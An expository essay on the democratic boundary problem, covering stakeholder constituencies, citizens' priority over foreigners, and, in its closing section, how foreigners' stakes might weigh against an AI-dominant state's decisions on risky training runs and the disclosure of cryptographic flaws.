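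But small units don't always match the people their decisions affect. A rich suburb with its own government can keep its taxes out of the city's schools, even if most of its residents work in the city. Ordinary levels of government are also nested, while a decision's effects may cross their borders. No Swedish authority covered both the Barsebäck power station and Copenhagen. A joint vote of Sweden and Denmark would have covered both, but would have included people in the Arctic with almost nothing at stake. A constituency just for the power station could have included only the two nearby shores.

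In a chapter of Bowman's collection, David Miller distinguishes a democratic body's constituency (who may take part), its domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and its scope (which issues it may decide). Oxford City Council, for instance, can decide about rubbish collection within the city, but not about health services. If the three don't fit together, changing any one of them may help. At Barsebäck, Sweden could have given Danes a vote on the site, limited its decisions on reactors to places far from the border, or handed the whole subject to a joint body.

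Miller also warns that admitting people may not help them. The majority may outvote them, as the Peruvians outvote the Bolivians in Stilz's example, or even harden its position when newcomers challenge it.

### Global stakeholder democracy

The political theorist Terry Macdonald has developed the idea of cross-border constituencies in most detail. *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (Macdonald 2008) starts from power rather than territory. *We the stakeholders* (Brandi 2009), a review of the book, explains the scheme as follows.

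1. Find an organisation whose power limits the autonomy of a group of people in a problematic way. Macdonald calls this "public power", whether a state, a company, an international organisation or a charity holds it.
2. Everyone whose autonomy it limits in this way belongs to that organisation's stakeholder community, wherever they live.
3. These people authorise representatives, who try to reach agreement by discussion.
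4. They also have ways to hold those with power over them to account.
5. If the representatives can't agree, representatives of states settle the matter by a vote.

Suppose a European clothing brand sets the prices and delivery dates for factories in Nicaragua and Cambodia. Its decisions may largely determine the workers' pay and hours, but the workers can't vote in Europe, and their own governments may have little control over the brand. In Macdonald's scheme, workers in both countries would belong to the brand's constituency. The Nicaraguan workers would also belong to their state's constituency, and perhaps to the constituency of a charity running the local clinic.

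Elections for every such body would be hard to run. A state can hold one general election because its ministries and courts govern roughly the same population, so voters can control unelected officials through elected ones. The brand and the charity have different constituencies and no common government. Each would need its own electoral roll and protection against fraud in several countries.

Macdonald therefore looks for other ways to provide the authorisation and accountability that elections provide. Authorisation means that people specify which tasks a representative may carry out, and that the representative receives the means to do them. Accountability requires that people can see what those in power are doing and can take away their power if they misuse it. A charity's donors, for example, would first seek a mandate from the people it serves, and would cut its funds if those people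 judged that it had failed.

This last step is the weakest, because the donors control the money. Brandi points out that donors in rich countries may have little in common with, say, indigenous peoples in a very poor country, and may follow their own interests. The financial crisis of the time also forced some charities to close, regardless of what the people they served thought of them. In an election, by contrast, voters can remove a representative without a third party's help.

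Starting from an organisation's power also leaves some harms that no organisation is answerable for. Brandi gives the example of tax competition, in which each country cuts its taxes because others might attract its investors. Together these cuts limit what every government can do, but no single organisation imposes the limit. People may need a new institution before they can have a say in that limit. Macdonald makes the related point in *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’* that settling who decides is not enough, because a group also needs institutions able to carry out its decisions. For example, a constituency of everyone who depends on a fishery would achieve little if no institution could enforce its decisions on trawlers.

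Macdonald (2011) presents stakeholder constituencies as at least part of the way to make global politics democratic, though she does not want to abolish states. In *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, she treats the all-affected principle as a rule for distributing power within institutions, not as ethical advice to the people who run them.

### Fixed membership or shifting circles

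Archon Fung (2013) would let constituencies change a great deal from one issue to the next. In *The Principle of Affected Interests*, he argues that people should be able to influence any organisation whose actions regularly or deeply affect their interests. Climate change, local schools and international labour conditions affect different sets of people, so each person would belong to several constituencies, and these memberships would change as organisations and their effects changed. His argument depends on the claim that national laws no longer protect people adequately against companies, foreign governments and other outside forces. He accepts that if this is false, he has given no reason to look beyond the state.

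Warren also thinks of a person as a bundle of interests, each shared with different people. Some of these groups are only "latent" constituencies, because nobody represents them. But Warren relies on states to give everyone equal rights to speak, organise, protest and go to court, and expects people to use those rights where they have most at stake. Elections are less flexible because voters must choose between whole party programmes. Warren observes that Brazilians can hardly vote against corruption, though they can organise, strike and sue over it.

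Gould changes the least, because she keeps equal membership for people who share a continuing activity and applies her human rights test only to outsiders. In a chapter of *Taming Economic Power* (Fung and Gray, 2024), she objects that Fung's approach would require a new list of affected people for each decision. Drawing up the lists would be cumbersome, and powerful people could influence who was on them. Members would also lose the equality they have as citizens.

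If a mine polluted a river, Gould would have the miners run the company as equals and give villagers downstream a right to be heard or, in serious cases, to vote. Fung would count the villagers as members for as long as the mine affected them. Warren would make sure they had the rights they needed to organise against it. Gould's objection is serious if officials must assemble every constituency from scratch, but it is weaker against Fung's proposal, which starts with existing organisations and adjusts who can influence them. Fung also regards equal citizenship and the all-affected principle as complementary.

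### How the Forest Stewardship Council divides its votes

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, divides votes by interest instead of territory. It sets standards for managing forests, and companies that meet them can put its label on their wood and paper. Each member belongs to one of three chambers. The environmental chamber includes conservation groups, the social chamber includes trade unions and indigenous peoples' organisations, and the economic chamber includes forest owners, timber companies and retailers.

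Each chamber has a third of the votes in the General Assembly. Within each chamber, members from richer countries have half the votes and members from poorer countries have the other half. This makes six groups, each with a sixth of the total.

Suppose 300 companies from richer countries belong to the economic chamber, and 50 organisations from poorer countries belong to the social chamber. Each group has a sixth of the total vote, so each company has 1/1,800 and each organisation has 1/300, or six times as much. If 300 more companies joined the first group, each company's vote would halve and the group would still have a sixth. Because each group's share is fixed, no interest can take over the council by recruiting members, although a company could still gain on others in its own group by registering its subsidiaries.

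The shares come from bargaining, not from measuring stakes. Economic interests had a quarter of the votes at first and a third after the FSC adopted equal thirds in 1996, but timber companies' stake in forests had surely not grown by a third in three years. Equal thirds are still a reasonable compromise if nobody can agree on a measurement, because no chamber can win alone. Two united chambers could outvote the third if a simple majority were enough, so the rules require broader support.

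The council has less power over forests than one might assume from its voting rules. Companies that dislike its standards can leave or use a rival label. People who live in a forest can influence the council only by joining it or by finding a member to speak for them. Its standards do not help people whose forest is uncertified.

### When separate votes produce a bad package

Separate constituencies work best when issues are independent. Suppose three neighbourhoods of equal size, A, B and C, all have a stake in a reservoir, a road and a clinic, and a separate board decides on each project. Each neighbourhood wants two of the projects, and would gain 6 units from each and nothing from the third. One project would cost each neighbourhood 2 units in tax, and two would cost 5 in total. All three would cost 15, because the town would have to borrow on very bad terms.

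The table shows what each project would be worth to each neighbourhood if it were the only one, and what all three would be worth together.

| | Reservoir | Road | Clinic | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes (+4) | Yes (+4) | No (−2) | −3 |
| B | Yes (+4) | No (−2) | Yes (+4) | −3 |
| C | No (−2) | Yes (+4) | Yes (+4) | −3 |
| Vote | Passes 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 | Passes 2 to 1 | Everyone would prefer none |

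If the boards vote separately, all three projects pass, and every neighbourhood ends up worse off than if the town had built nothing. Weighting the votes by stakes doesn't help, since each project then passes by 8 to 2.

The boards could avoid this by voting in turn. Once the reservoir has passed, the road adds 3 units to each neighbourhood's tax, so A and C still support it. The clinic would then add 10 units, and all three neighbourhoods would reject it. A would end up with 7 units, and B and C with 1 each. If the road came last instead, B would end up with the 7 units. Someone would have to set the order, and would largely decide who benefits by doing so.

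Defenders can reply that many issues hardly interact. If each project's value and cost didn't depend on the others, stake-weighted votes could not produce a package that was worse for everyone than some alternative. Each vote would choose the option with the higher total net benefit, so the whole package would have the highest possible total. Any package that was better for everyone would need a higher total.

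This reply requires everyone with a stake to vote on every issue, and separate constituencies usually leave out people with small stakes. Suppose a country has ten groups of equal size, each with its own board. Each board can approve a project that gives its own group 6 units and costs every group 1 unit in tax. Each project gives the board's own group a net gain of 5 units, so all ten boards approve their projects, and each group receives 6 units and pays 10. If all taxpayers had voted in proportion to their stakes, they would have rejected every project by 9 to 5, but including them would recreate a single electorate. The government could instead make each group pay for its own project, but then poor people might have to go without a clinic.

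Even when every project is worth its cost, there may not be enough money for all of them. A health board can compare two hospitals, but it has no authority to decide whether a hospital matters more than a school. In *The principle of affected interests and the decline of the nation state*, Levine argues that citizens responsible for many subjects can weigh conflicting claims, and that a politics made up only of affected interests would lose this ability.

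One solution is to let a general parliament set the budgets and leave the boards to decide how to spend them. Macdonald's scheme has a similar safeguard, since states decide when stakeholders can't agree. But stakeholders who expect the states to take their side have little reason to compromise. Brandi concludes that a significant part of the scheme therefore becomes indirect democracy through states.

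### Defining the issue and speaking for those affected

Someone must also define each issue. A plan to cut down a forest could be treated as an issue about jobs, the homes of the people who live there, or the climate. Treating it as an issue about jobs suggests a constituency of local workers, many of whom may support the plan, while treating it as an issue about the climate suggests nearly everyone alive. The choice matters because, on Miller's distinction, changing a body's scope can change who belongs in its constituency. Miller adds that even an agreed definition may not settle which body should decide. Fishermen clearly have an interest in fishing quotas, but that doesn't show whether a local, national or regional body should set them.

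Weighting would make disputes over definitions less important, as it does with disputes over boundaries. Without weights, a government could at least let people challenge their exclusion before a decision takes effect.

Once a constituency exists, well-organised groups are likely to speak for it. Warren accepts that consultations with "stakeholders" often favour permanent lobbyists and business interests. He also defends self-appointed representatives, who can organise people nobody else represents. But people in a weak position may struggle to correct someone who misrepresents them.

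Labour standards are an example. *Accountability-by-Proxy in Transnational Non-State Governance* (Koenig-Archibugi and Kate Macdonald, 2013) examines three private schemes for improving conditions in factories and on farms. In most schemes of this kind, activists and consumers hold the managers to account on behalf of workers in poorer countries. Yet the workers sometimes seem not to welcome the results. For instance, a consumer might prefer a ban on overtime, while a worker would rather be paid more for it.

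One remedy is to prefer organisations that the affected people control. *Transnational Representation in Global Labour Governance and the Politics of Input Legitimacy* (Reinecke and Donaghey, 2021) contrasts campaigning groups, which claim to represent workers, with trade unions, which have structures for representing them. Unions can exclude people too, especially those without a job, but their members can usually vote the leaders out. Warren mentions another remedy, which is to choose a panel from the affected population more or less at random. This prevents lobbyists from filling the seats, though they may still try to persuade the panel's members.

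Few people have time to take part in many constituencies. Someone who belonged to 200 of them and gave each an hour a year would spend five forty-hour weeks on them. People with more education, money or free time could take part in more of them, so influence would be very unequal even if everyone had the same right to participate. Brandi notes that a general election at least gives everyone an equal vote, while discussions among stakeholders don't guarantee everyone an equal say.

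Fung and Warren don't expect everyone to take part in everything. Fung counts indirect influence, such as delegating one's say to others, and passive influence, which requires no action. Warren thinks people sensibly use their rights on the issues that matter most to them. This is a good answer for a parent who ignores the harbour board and attends every school meeting, but it is less convincing for a worker with two jobs who has a great deal at stake in both the harbour and the school.

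### Whether equality needs a lasting electorate

Miller argues that political equality also favours a stable body that decides many issues. In a single vote, the majority usually gets its way and the minority has no influence on the result, but over a long series of votes each member can expect to be on the winning side more often than not. If a new body forms for each decision, its members don't have that series of votes together.

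This is not decisive, because a person who belongs to many separate constituencies could also win in most of them. But with separate constituencies, the people who outvote someone on one issue might never need that person's support on another. In a lasting body they probably will need it, so they have a reason to compromise. Miller thinks solidarity among members has a similar effect, and also makes people more willing to obey decisions they dislike.

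The argument fails if the same majority wins every time. A linguistic minority that always loses national votes on its schools might do much better with its own constituency, and Miller accepts that redrawing boundaries may be right in such cases. The case for a separate constituency is therefore strongest where a general electorate would repeatedly override the same people, or where a decision's main effects cross a border. It is weakest for taxes and budgets, where nearly every choice affects how much money is left for the others.

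## Whether citizens keep a special claim

Suppose a factory stands beside a border. Its smoke damages the lungs of Elena, a citizen of the country that licensed it, and of Marta, who lives equally close on the other side. They have an equal stake in whether it stays open, so under the proportionality principle they should have equal power over the decision. Many people would give Elena more power because her own government is deciding.

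Some of them may think that citizens usually have more at stake in what their state does. That belief fits the proportionality principle, but it doesn't give Elena more say here, because the smoke harms both women equally. Others think citizenship itself entitles her to more say.

### How far larger stakes explain citizens' priority

A state taxes, schools and polices the people who live in it, so they generally have much more at stake in its decisions than people elsewhere. Thomas Christiano goes further and claims that citizens have roughly equal stakes, because they share a "common world" in which nearly everyone's fundamental interests are bound up together. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, the political theorist Sarah Song (2012) doubts this, because people's fundamental interests are increasingly bound up with those of people in other countries too.

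In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, a chapter of Bowman's collection, Goodin explains why states once seemed the natural units. He observes that people who live near each other tend to interact more often, on more subjects, more deeply and with more certainty. This gives them two reasons to share a government. First, each cares what the others do, so all can gain by deciding together. Second, standing rules save them from bargaining over every dispute, much as keeping a staff saves an employer from recruiting new workers every morning.

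Goodin imagines a community like the Swiss mountain republic of Graubünden in the seventeenth century, so cut off that its decisions affected only its own people. Everyone with a claim to a vote there would have lived nearby. But Goodin treats nearness only as a proxy for dense interaction, so the same reasons for giving people a vote now apply to distant people with whom we have frequent and deep dealings.

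This is a good argument against treating distance as important in itself. States would still have plenty to do, since Goodin accepts that nearness is a fair guide on many matters. But if citizens' priority rests only on their stakes, they lose it whenever foreigners have more at stake. Song gives the example of American trade decisions that affect the basic interests of many Latin Americans but much less important interests of many US citizens. Weighting by stakes would give the Latin Americans the greater say. It would also take influence from citizens who had emigrated for good and give it to foreigners who had settled in the country. Anyone who rejects these results needs a reason why citizenship matters apart from stakes.

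### Subjection to the state's laws

Elena's government can tax her, conscript her and send her to prison. Under the all-subjected principle, this power over her gives her a claim to help make its laws. Miller, in Bowman's collection, explains that being able to speak and vote gives people some protection against domination, though never complete.

Yet this reason hardly applies to the factory, because a licensing law binds its owner and not the people who breathe the smoke. In *Giving Those Subject to the Law a Vote*, a chapter of the same collection, Goodin and Arrhenius ask whether only polluters, and not the people who drink the polluted water, should vote on pollution laws. They add that a state can go to war, leave a treaty or close its borders without passing any law.

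Noncitizens can also be subject to a country's laws. Foreign residents must obey them, and some apply even to people who have never visited the country. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 forbids anyone anywhere to give material support to terrorists. If Sweden banned betting websites on its territory, an Australian who ran one in Sweden from home in Australia could face prosecution.

Miller replies that subjection matters when a state's laws shape someone's life by opening some options and closing others, and that a merely hypothetical threat of punishment isn't enough. When states claim authority over foreigners abroad, he would generally prefer them to give up that claim and arrange with other states to control cross-border crime, rather than give those foreigners a vote.

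This is a sensible reply, but it makes subjection a matter of degree. Someone who spends half of every year in South Africa is more subject to its laws than someone who visits for a week. Miller has also suggested that people should have a vote if a significant proportion of a state's laws apply to them. Goodin and Arrhenius object that counting laws means little, since one act can impose as many duties as ten others, and a few laws with heavy penalties may matter more than all the rest. To decide which laws matter, we have to ask how much they affect the person. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) therefore suggest treating subjection as one way of being affected.

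If they are right, being subject to conscription or criminal law gives residents a larger share of power over those laws because they have more at stake. It supports full control by residents only when a law binds them and hardly affects anyone else. Even then, control belongs to everyone who lives under the law, citizen or not.

### Whether border controls give outsiders a vote

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh uses the idea of subjection to challenge one of the powers that states guard most closely. Song presents his argument as follows.

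1. Coercion invades a person's autonomy, so a state must justify it to the people it coerces.
2. A democratic justification requires more than good reasons. Those people must be able to take part in the political process that decides how the state uses its power.
3. Border controls coerce foreigners, through guards who use force, laws that authorise force and laws that threaten punishment.
4. So foreigners are entitled to take part in deciding a state's border controls.

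Abizadeh argues that the demos has no natural limit and that border controls can be legitimate only under institutions that give both citizens and foreigners a voice.

One could object that foreigners can avoid this coercion by staying at home. Song points out that most native-born citizens never consented to their state's power either, and that a person who wants to cross the border can't escape the threat of force. Miller would let foreigners who might be coerced send representatives to speak to the legislature before it decides. Song thinks the argument requires more than this, but she sees the argument's tendency towards a worldwide electorate as a reason to doubt the principle behind it.

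In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini (2024) argues that coercing people doesn't always require giving them a say. If a stranger insists on entering someone's flat, the police may keep the stranger out without giving them a vote. The example shows this, but it doesn't settle the case of borders, because we already accept that the occupant has a right to exclude strangers from the flat, whereas Abizadeh is asking whether a state has such a right over a country.

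Rodin (2025) argues in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?* that Abizadeh's approach would leave the question of legitimacy permanently open, and that a state needs to be legitimate only to its own citizens. That may explain why citizens should obey their government, but it can't show that a government treats other people acceptably.

Stakes give a more exact answer than coercion does. American border law threatens both a contented pensioner in Oslo and a family fleeing a civil war, but only the family has much to lose from it. Proportional voice would give the family a considerable say and the pensioner almost none. Citizens would also have a say, because immigration can affect their wages, rents and schools, but neither citizens nor foreigners would have full control.

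### A shared political will

Stilz argues that citizens have a claim that doesn't depend on having more at stake. On her account, people govern themselves when they value a political enterprise they share and their institutions match their common commitments about how to run it. She calls these commitments a shared political will. She compares this with an academic department choosing new colleagues. A member who often loses the vote may still want the department to decide, and would feel disrespected if the dean overruled it, even to appoint that member's own favourite.

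Counting votes can't produce this kind of self-government. Stilz imagines that in 1945 the United States annexed the part of Germany it occupied, after a joint referendum in which the Americans outvoted the Germans. Weighting the votes by stakes would have helped the Germans, who had far more to lose. But if enough Americans had each stood to gain a little, they could still have won, and the annexation would still have been wrong. This is good evidence that a people's claim to govern itself doesn't depend only on how much its members have at stake.

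The claim also supports full control, not just a larger share. Stilz considers the Navajo Nation's decision about whether to teach in English or Navajo in its elementary schools. The choice affects textbook sellers and English teachers elsewhere, but she thinks it belongs to the Navajo alone. A proportional vote would give the sellers a little power over how another people educates its children.

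However, a shared will doesn't always match citizenship. Many citizens may feel no attachment to their state, while foreigners who have lived there for years may care about it deeply. Stilz accepts that this can be a reason to redraw boundaries or give an alienated minority its own institutions. She also holds that a people could govern itself through a trusted monarch, provided it could change the system. Her argument therefore supports protecting a group from control by outsiders, but it doesn't show why each member should have a vote. For that, Stilz relies on the value of publicly treating citizens as equals.

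### Solidarity and trust

Another argument is that democracy works only if its members care about one another. Song calls solidarity an instrumental condition of political equality, meaning that equality depends on it in practice. Solidarity makes people more willing to compromise, and it supports redistribution. Self-interest may persuade people to pay for insurance against their own bad luck, but Song thinks it can't sustain food aid or housing subsidies for people worse off than they are.

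According to Miller, some people think any group can develop this concern by cooperating over time, while others think its members must already share an identity, such as a common culture. He suggests that which view is right may depend on how much we expect from democracy, since deciding mainly by deliberation requires more trust than counting votes does.

Solidarity is a good reason to keep a lasting electorate in charge of taxes, welfare and public services, where people make sacrifices for one another over many years, but a much weaker reason to exclude foreigners from a few decisions that seriously affect them. Giving Danes some say over the reactors at Barsebäck would hardly have made Swedes less willing to pay for one another's hospitals. The argument also depends on consequences, so it would fail wherever including outsiders did not damage trust.

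In foreign affairs, solidarity may even count against leaving citizens in sole control. Stilz expects people to put their compatriots' interests before those of distant strangers, even when they understand both. An electorate whose members care deeply about each other may therefore be very good at sharing a policy's burdens among themselves but also quite willing to pass them on to foreigners.

### Contribution and the Brexit referendum

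People who keep a cooperative scheme going might deserve a say in its terms. This would explain why citizens who pay taxes, serve on juries and care for the next generation have a claim that foreigners lack. Fung and Gray attribute an argument of this kind to Valentini, an Italian citizen who had lived in Britain for years but could not vote in the 2016 Brexit referendum.

Valentini's own explanation is different. Being excluded from the Brexit referendum troubled her more than being excluded from that year's American presidential election, although she thought the American result mattered more to her. She could escape Brexit by moving back to the continent, and later did, but she doubted that anyone could escape the effects of a Trump presidency. So the size of her stake can't explain why she felt more wronged by Britain.

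Contribution doesn't explain it well either. Valentini had no similar complaint about being unable to vote in ordinary British elections, though she contributed to British society throughout. Most long-term residents could also have become citizens. She thinks two other facts matter more. Britain could easily have let long-term residents from the EU vote, whereas nobody could run an American election for the whole world. Those residents had also moved to Britain believing that its EU membership guaranteed their rights, so Britain seemed to be changing the terms of an agreement on its own. Valentini admits this is open to dispute, since every member state had a right to leave.

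The difficulty of holding a world election prevents America from giving everyone a full vote, but it doesn't rule out a hearing or some other limited say. The point about changed terms is stronger. As Valentini says of contracts, either all the parties should take part in changing the terms, or the change should leave the excluded parties' rights and duties as they were. Britain could therefore have met much of the complaint by securing EU residents' rights before the referendum, even without giving them a vote.

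Contribution has other problems as a basis for citizens' priority. It could justify more say over pensions or taxes, but young children and some severely disabled people contribute little, and hardly anyone thinks their interests should count for less. A seamstress in Cambodia may also contribute more to the Swedish economy than a Swedish citizen who emigrated decades ago. And if people's shares rose with what they paid in, rich citizens would have more votes than poor ones, just as rich countries have more votes at the IMF. Contribution is therefore at most a reason to include people in decisions about a scheme they help sustain. It doesn't justify giving citizens full control, or any priority over foreigners who contribute as much.

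### Decisions whose main effects fall abroad

Of these arguments, only the one from self-determination clearly supports giving citizens full control even when outsiders have a stake. Stilz holds that a people may make decisions that affect outsiders' interests, but that it isn't entitled to harm outsiders significantly or threaten their essential rights.

Self-determination is valuable because it lets people see their own values in the institutions that govern them, and this supports the same limit. A decision to bomb another country or poison its rivers mostly shapes other people's lives and leaves them less able to govern themselves. Citizens can have a lot at stake in such a decision, especially if they have to fight, but their right to run their own affairs doesn't give them control over it.

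Yet some decisions seem to belong to citizens even when nearly all the effects are abroad. Suppose a government has money to give to one of two countries, neither of which has a right to it. Almost all the stakes in the choice belong to the people of those two countries, so under strict proportionality they would make it, and the larger or needier country would probably vote the money to itself. But it seems reasonable for the donor country's citizens to choose, just as Valentini thinks a person should decide which charity receives their money.

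So we need to know both where the effects fall and whether foreigners are losing something they have a claim to or missing out on something nobody owes them. People often disagree about which of these is happening. For example, a rich country that has emitted greenhouse gases for a century may call its payments to flooded countries gifts, while those countries regard them as compensation.

### A mixed view

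One might combine these ideas by letting citizens control internal matters and giving foreigners more say the more a decision's effects cross the border. Goodin proposes something similar, in which local decisions would stay local and a higher tier of government with limited powers would handle those that affect or bind people in several countries. Everyone would have one vote for representatives at that level, because he expects differences in people's stakes to balance out over a wide range of issues.

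They may not balance if one country is always upstream or upwind. In Stilz's example of factory smoke, the Peruvians could outvote the Bolivians downwind every time. Weighting votes by stakes would help, but by itself it gives citizens no priority. To favour them, we could multiply foreigners' stakes by foreigners' share of the total stake. If foreigners had 10 per cent of the total, each unit of their stake would count as a tenth of a unit.

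| Foreigners' share of the total stake | Their share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 62% | 50% |
| 90% | 89% |

This rule keeps foreigners almost entirely out of internal matters and removes most of the citizens' advantage when nearly everything at stake is abroad. It works badly when the stakes are more evenly split. Suppose a limit on the smoke would harm Peruvians by 45 million units and benefit Bolivians by 55 million, and everyone votes for their own side. The limit would pass with plain proportional weights, but the mixed rule shrinks the Bolivians' votes to about 30 million, so it fails. The extra weight lets Peruvians impose a harm larger than their own benefit, which none of the arguments for citizens' priority can justify.

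Dividing the decision would be better. Everyone affected could vote on how much smoke may cross the border, with no bonus for citizens. Peruvians alone could then decide how to meet the limit, which they might do by fitting filters, taxing emissions or closing the oldest plants. A Bolivian company that makes filters would have a stake in that choice but no vote, just as the textbook sellers would have no vote on the language of Navajo schools. Citizenship would then count in itself, since strict proportionality would give the company some weight.

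But the two decisions are connected. Suppose filters would cost Peruvians 45 million units and closing plants would cost them 70 million. If Peru announced that it would close plants, its stake in the first vote would appear to exceed Bolivia's 55 million, and the limit would fail. Whoever set the weights would have to base them on the cheapest reasonable way of meeting the limit, whatever Peru said it would do.

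Some decisions can't be divided. A tariff on imported sugar, for example, may keep domestic growers in business and ruin foreign ones. The foreign growers get no say if a country may buy from whomever it likes, since they are then only losing customers, but they might have most of the weight if losing their living counts as a significant harm. Their say therefore depends heavily on one disputed judgement, as it does with a significance threshold.

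Counting only vital interests would help a little, because growers on both sides who might lose their living would have weight, while trading companies facing lower profits would not. The foreigners' case would be even stronger if the country had spent twenty years encouraging them to plant sugar for its market, because it would then be changing terms they had relied on, as Valentini thinks Britain did. The country's own courts would be poorly placed to decide whether this had happened. Under the mixed view, citizens keep full control of whatever counts as internal, so someone other than the state has to decide what is internal.

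## How foreigners' stakes would count against an AI-dominant state's citizens

The question of who decides which issues are internal matters much more when one state's choices reach nearly everyone. An AI-dominant state is one whose lead in AI lets it make choices that other states cannot match, block or escape. No country fully fits that description at the end of 2026, but the United States comes closest.

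### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research group's running survey, estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading chips, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

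The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. Both could be true, since several months of progress may add only a few points to a test score.

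American decisions already affect AI development elsewhere. US export controls limit the main ways the Chinese company Huawei could produce more AI computing power, and Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026. Companies abroad that rent computing power from Amazon or Microsoft can rent only what American law allows. Chinese decisions can reach just as far, because nobody can recall a powerful model once a Chinese company has published it for anyone to download.

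Other countries still have some power to block the American expansion. Taiwan could in principle stop much of it, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*). Most countries have nothing comparable to bargain with.

### When foreigners outweigh citizens

About 340 million people live in the United States and about 7.9 billion, roughly 23 times as many, live elsewhere. If people have a say in proportion to their stakes in a decision, foreigners together have more say than Americans once the average foreigner's stake exceeds about one twenty-third of the average American's.

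The 340 million includes more than 20 million residents who are not citizens. Counting them as foreigners lowers the figure from 4.3 per cent to about 4 per cent. For a state of 1.4 billion people, such as China, the figure is about 20 per cent.

| Foreigners' average stake, compared with a citizen's | Foreigners' share of the weight, state of 340 million | Foreigners' share of the weight, state of 1.4 billion |
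|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 5% |
| 4.3% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 70% | 33% |
| 20% | 82% | 49% |
| 100% | 96% | 83% |

So a large state keeps control of many more decisions than a small one whose choices affect foreigners just as much. If a country of 10 million led the world in AI, foreigners would outweigh its citizens once their average stake passed about an eighth of one per cent of the average citizen's.

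Foreigners would hold most of the weight, but they wouldn't necessarily decide the result, because they would rarely vote as a bloc. Many of them gain from fast AI progress, such as a patient in Lagos who may be waiting for a treatment that AI could help discover, or chip workers in Taiwan, who do well when American companies spend heavily. Others have reason to oppose it. A call-centre worker in Manila expects to lose a job to AI, and chip workers at Huawei might prefer a slower American pace.

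Suppose foreigners have on average a tenth as much at stake as Americans, which gives them 70 per cent of the total weight. If Americans split 60 to 40 and foreigners split evenly, the American majority wins. Foreigners would have to vote about 54 to 46 the other way to overturn that majority, and about 72 to 28 to overturn a unanimous American vote.

### Three decisions under three voting rules

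The effects in the next table are invented, but the facts behind two of the decisions are real. In a national vote, only citizens vote, with one vote each. The stake-weighted vote includes everyone in the world. Under the vital-interest threshold, citizens keep one vote each, and a foreigner also gets one if the decision puts at least 10 units of their vital interests at risk. This threshold resembles Gould's test for outsiders. Voters choose whichever option is better for them.

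| Proposal | Effect on each American | Effect on each foreigner | National vote | Stake-weighted vote | Vital-interest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit a risky training run | +50 | −30 | Passes | Fails, 14 to 1 | Fails, 23 to 1 |
| Tell every country about a security flaw at once | −2 | +0.5 | Fails | Passes, 6 to 1 | Fails |
| Tax data centres | +1 | −0.02 | Passes | Passes, 2 to 1 | Passes |

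### Permitting a risky training run

A company asks the US government to permit a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The run has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe that kills everyone. If a life is worth 100,000 units, as in the example of the dam, each person's expected loss from this risk is 50 units. The new model's benefits are worth 100 units to each American and 20 to each foreigner, so each American gains 50 on balance and each foreigner loses 30.

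In a national vote, self-interested Americans would all approve the run, even though it would be expected to kill about 4 million people, 96 per cent of them foreigners. In a stake-weighted vote, Americans would have 17 billion units of weight and foreigners 237 billion. Unlike the city that wanted the dam, Americans could not compensate the people they harmed. Even if Americans gave away everything they stood to gain, each foreigner would receive about 2 units but lose 30.

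The catastrophe would kill Americans too, so their self-interest gives foreigners some protection. With these benefits, Americans would reject any run with a risk above 1 in 1,000, and foreigners would accept any run with a risk below 1 in 5,000. The two groups would disagree only about runs with a risk between those figures. If the benefits were spread equally, the groups would never disagree.

The threshold gives the same answer as weighting in this case, because every foreigner has 50 units of vital interest at risk. It fails when the risk is smaller and only Americans benefit. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 12,500, which puts 8 units of each person's vital interest at risk. No foreigner reaches the threshold, so Americans approve the run, and the expected toll is about 630,000 foreign deaths. A weighted vote would reject the run by 2 to 1.

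People's stakes also depend on what would happen if the government refused permission. If a rival state were 50 per cent likely to carry out an equally dangerous run instead, American permission would add only 25 units of risk per person. Leaving aside any benefits from the rival's run, each foreigner would lose 5 units and each American would gain 75. The stake-weighted vote would still fail, but by about 3 to 2 instead of 14 to 1. If the rival were more than 60 per cent likely to go ahead, foreigners would gain on balance from American permission.

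A state's dominance increases foreigners' claim to a say because, if nobody else could carry out the run, its whole risk comes from one government's choice. Anyone who wants the run approved therefore has a reason to exaggerate how close the rival is, and the evidence is mixed enough to allow this. A 3 per cent gap suggests that a Chinese company could soon match the run, although a twentieth of the computing power suggests otherwise.

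### Telling the world about weak cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not mention reporting the weaknesses to any other government.

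Even in Britain, a close US ally, the National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. When journalists asked why the details were not public, the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, left the explanation to the US National Security Agency, saying such questions were "for NSA".

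People everywhere rely on cryptography to protect bank logins, private messages and city power grids (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Yet when the NSA and two other US agencies announced the discoveries on 2 December, they called for upgrades "with the interests of the American people front of mind". The NSA aimed its detailed guidance mainly at the US government's most sensitive networks and their contractors (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days after the announcement, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that AI companies should serve "the American people and the world" (quoted in Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

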